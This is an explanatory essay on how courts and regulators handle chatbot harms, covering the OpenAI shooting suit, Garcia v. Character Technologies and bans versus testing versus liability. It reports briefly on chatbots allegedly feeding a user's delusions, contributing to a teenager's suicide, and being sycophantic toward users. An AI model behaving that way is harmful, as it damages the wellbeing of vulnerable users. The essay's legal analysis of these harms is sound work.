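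Either of two defences could let OpenAI win litigation over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University without the court considering whether ChatGPT influenced the gunman. One is the company's argument that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The other is the constitutional right to free speech, though a widow whose husband died in the shooting has argued in federal court that it does not protect the company, as Law360 reports in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

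Courts can also act on a risk of harm before they rule on causation. In April 2026, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account locked for about three weeks, until a further hearing. His former girlfriend said that ChatGPT had fuelled his delusions about her and that he would use it to plan threats. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) describes the order as a temporary restraining order, so it was not a finding that her claims were true.

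### The Character.AI case

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of her claims to continue. At that stage the court had to treat her allegations as true, so it decided whether they would justify a claim if she proved them.

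Judges have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products, which makes it hard to sue over a book or a video game. In Garcia's case against the company behind Character.AI, the court avoided this obstacle by separating what the chatbots said from how the company had designed the app. Garcia complained that the app did not check users' ages, that its characters imitated human mannerisms, and that users could not exclude indecent material. The court held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that her claims arose from such defects, reasoning that the harmful conversations were possible only because of them.

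Anyone who uses the app can confirm that it has no age check, but it is much harder to show that one would have saved Sewell, since he might have lied about his age or used another chatbot. The design is also hard to separate from the conversations, because a missing age check could harm a child only through what the child then reads.

The court also let a claim continue that depended on what Sewell's mother, Garcia, would have done if warned. To claim that a missing warning caused an injury, a plaintiff has to argue that a warning would have made a difference. Garcia alleged that if she had known of the dangers, she would have kept Sewell off the app and looked for other help. A jury would have had to decide whether this was true.

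The two sides would probably have disputed the evidence at a trial. By Garcia's own account, a therapist had diagnosed Sewell with anxiety and a mood disorder and thought social media was causing his problems. The therapist didn't know that he was using Character.AI. The company's lawyers could have cited the diagnosis as another explanation, and Garcia's lawyers could have replied that the therapist was missing the most important fact.

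No jury heard these arguments. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle Garcia's suit and those of other families (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). A settlement may compensate a family without deciding whether the chatbot caused the death.

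The free-speech organisation FIRE objects to the ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* On its page about the case, it argues that the court barely examined the constitutional issues, and that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. The judge had said only that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage. If higher courts decide that it is speech, claims about what a chatbot wrote will become much harder to win, and plaintiffs' success will depend more on whether they can trace an injury to the chatbot's design.

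### Bans, tests and damages

Each approach makes some harms easier to deal with and leaves out others.

| Approach | What somebody has to show | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Banning a technique | The technique is likely to distort decisions and cause significant harm | False beliefs that nobody acts on, and small effects on many people |
| Testing before release | The model's effect on volunteers is below a chosen limit | Rare or slow harms, and harm to people whom the trial excludes |
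| Liability after injury | The product probably caused this person's injury | Harms too slight to sue over, and added risks that account for less than half of cases |

A ban can prevent harm, and it lets an authority act on good evidence about people in general. It works best against flagrant techniques, such as having a chatbot pretend to be a relative to steal money. It works less well against a chatbot that simply agrees with people, because agreement is often harmless and sometimes correct.

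Tests before release can also prevent harm, but the company usually chooses both the test and the limit. Google's critical level concerns deliberate misuse, so a chatbot could stay below it and still make some users dependent without anyone intending it.

Lawsuits come too late for the person who was injured, but they let lawyers demand internal documents that outside researchers could not see, and those documents may show that a company had foreseen the harm. An authority could use the same kind of evidence to enforce the European ban. Lawsuits also give companies a financial reason to test for harms that no regulator has asked about, although a company may worry that a bad result will be used against it in court.

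Official records of AI harm also tend to favour identifiable injuries. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents classes a set of news articles about persuasive chatbots as a "hazard" rather than an "incident", because the articles did not document a specific harm. The OECD's *Potential Manipulation by AI Chatbots Raises Ethical Concerns* notes that an AI generated this label and that it does not represent the organisation's official view. The distinction is reasonable, but a harm that shows up only in a comparison of averages may never be recorded as an incident.

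Ibrahim and colleagues found slightly lower satisfaction with social life among users of a sycophantic chatbot, which is a harm of this kind. The difference is probably too small for a regulator to call it significant harm, it is far below the severe harm that Google and OpenAI look for, and nobody is likely to sue over it.
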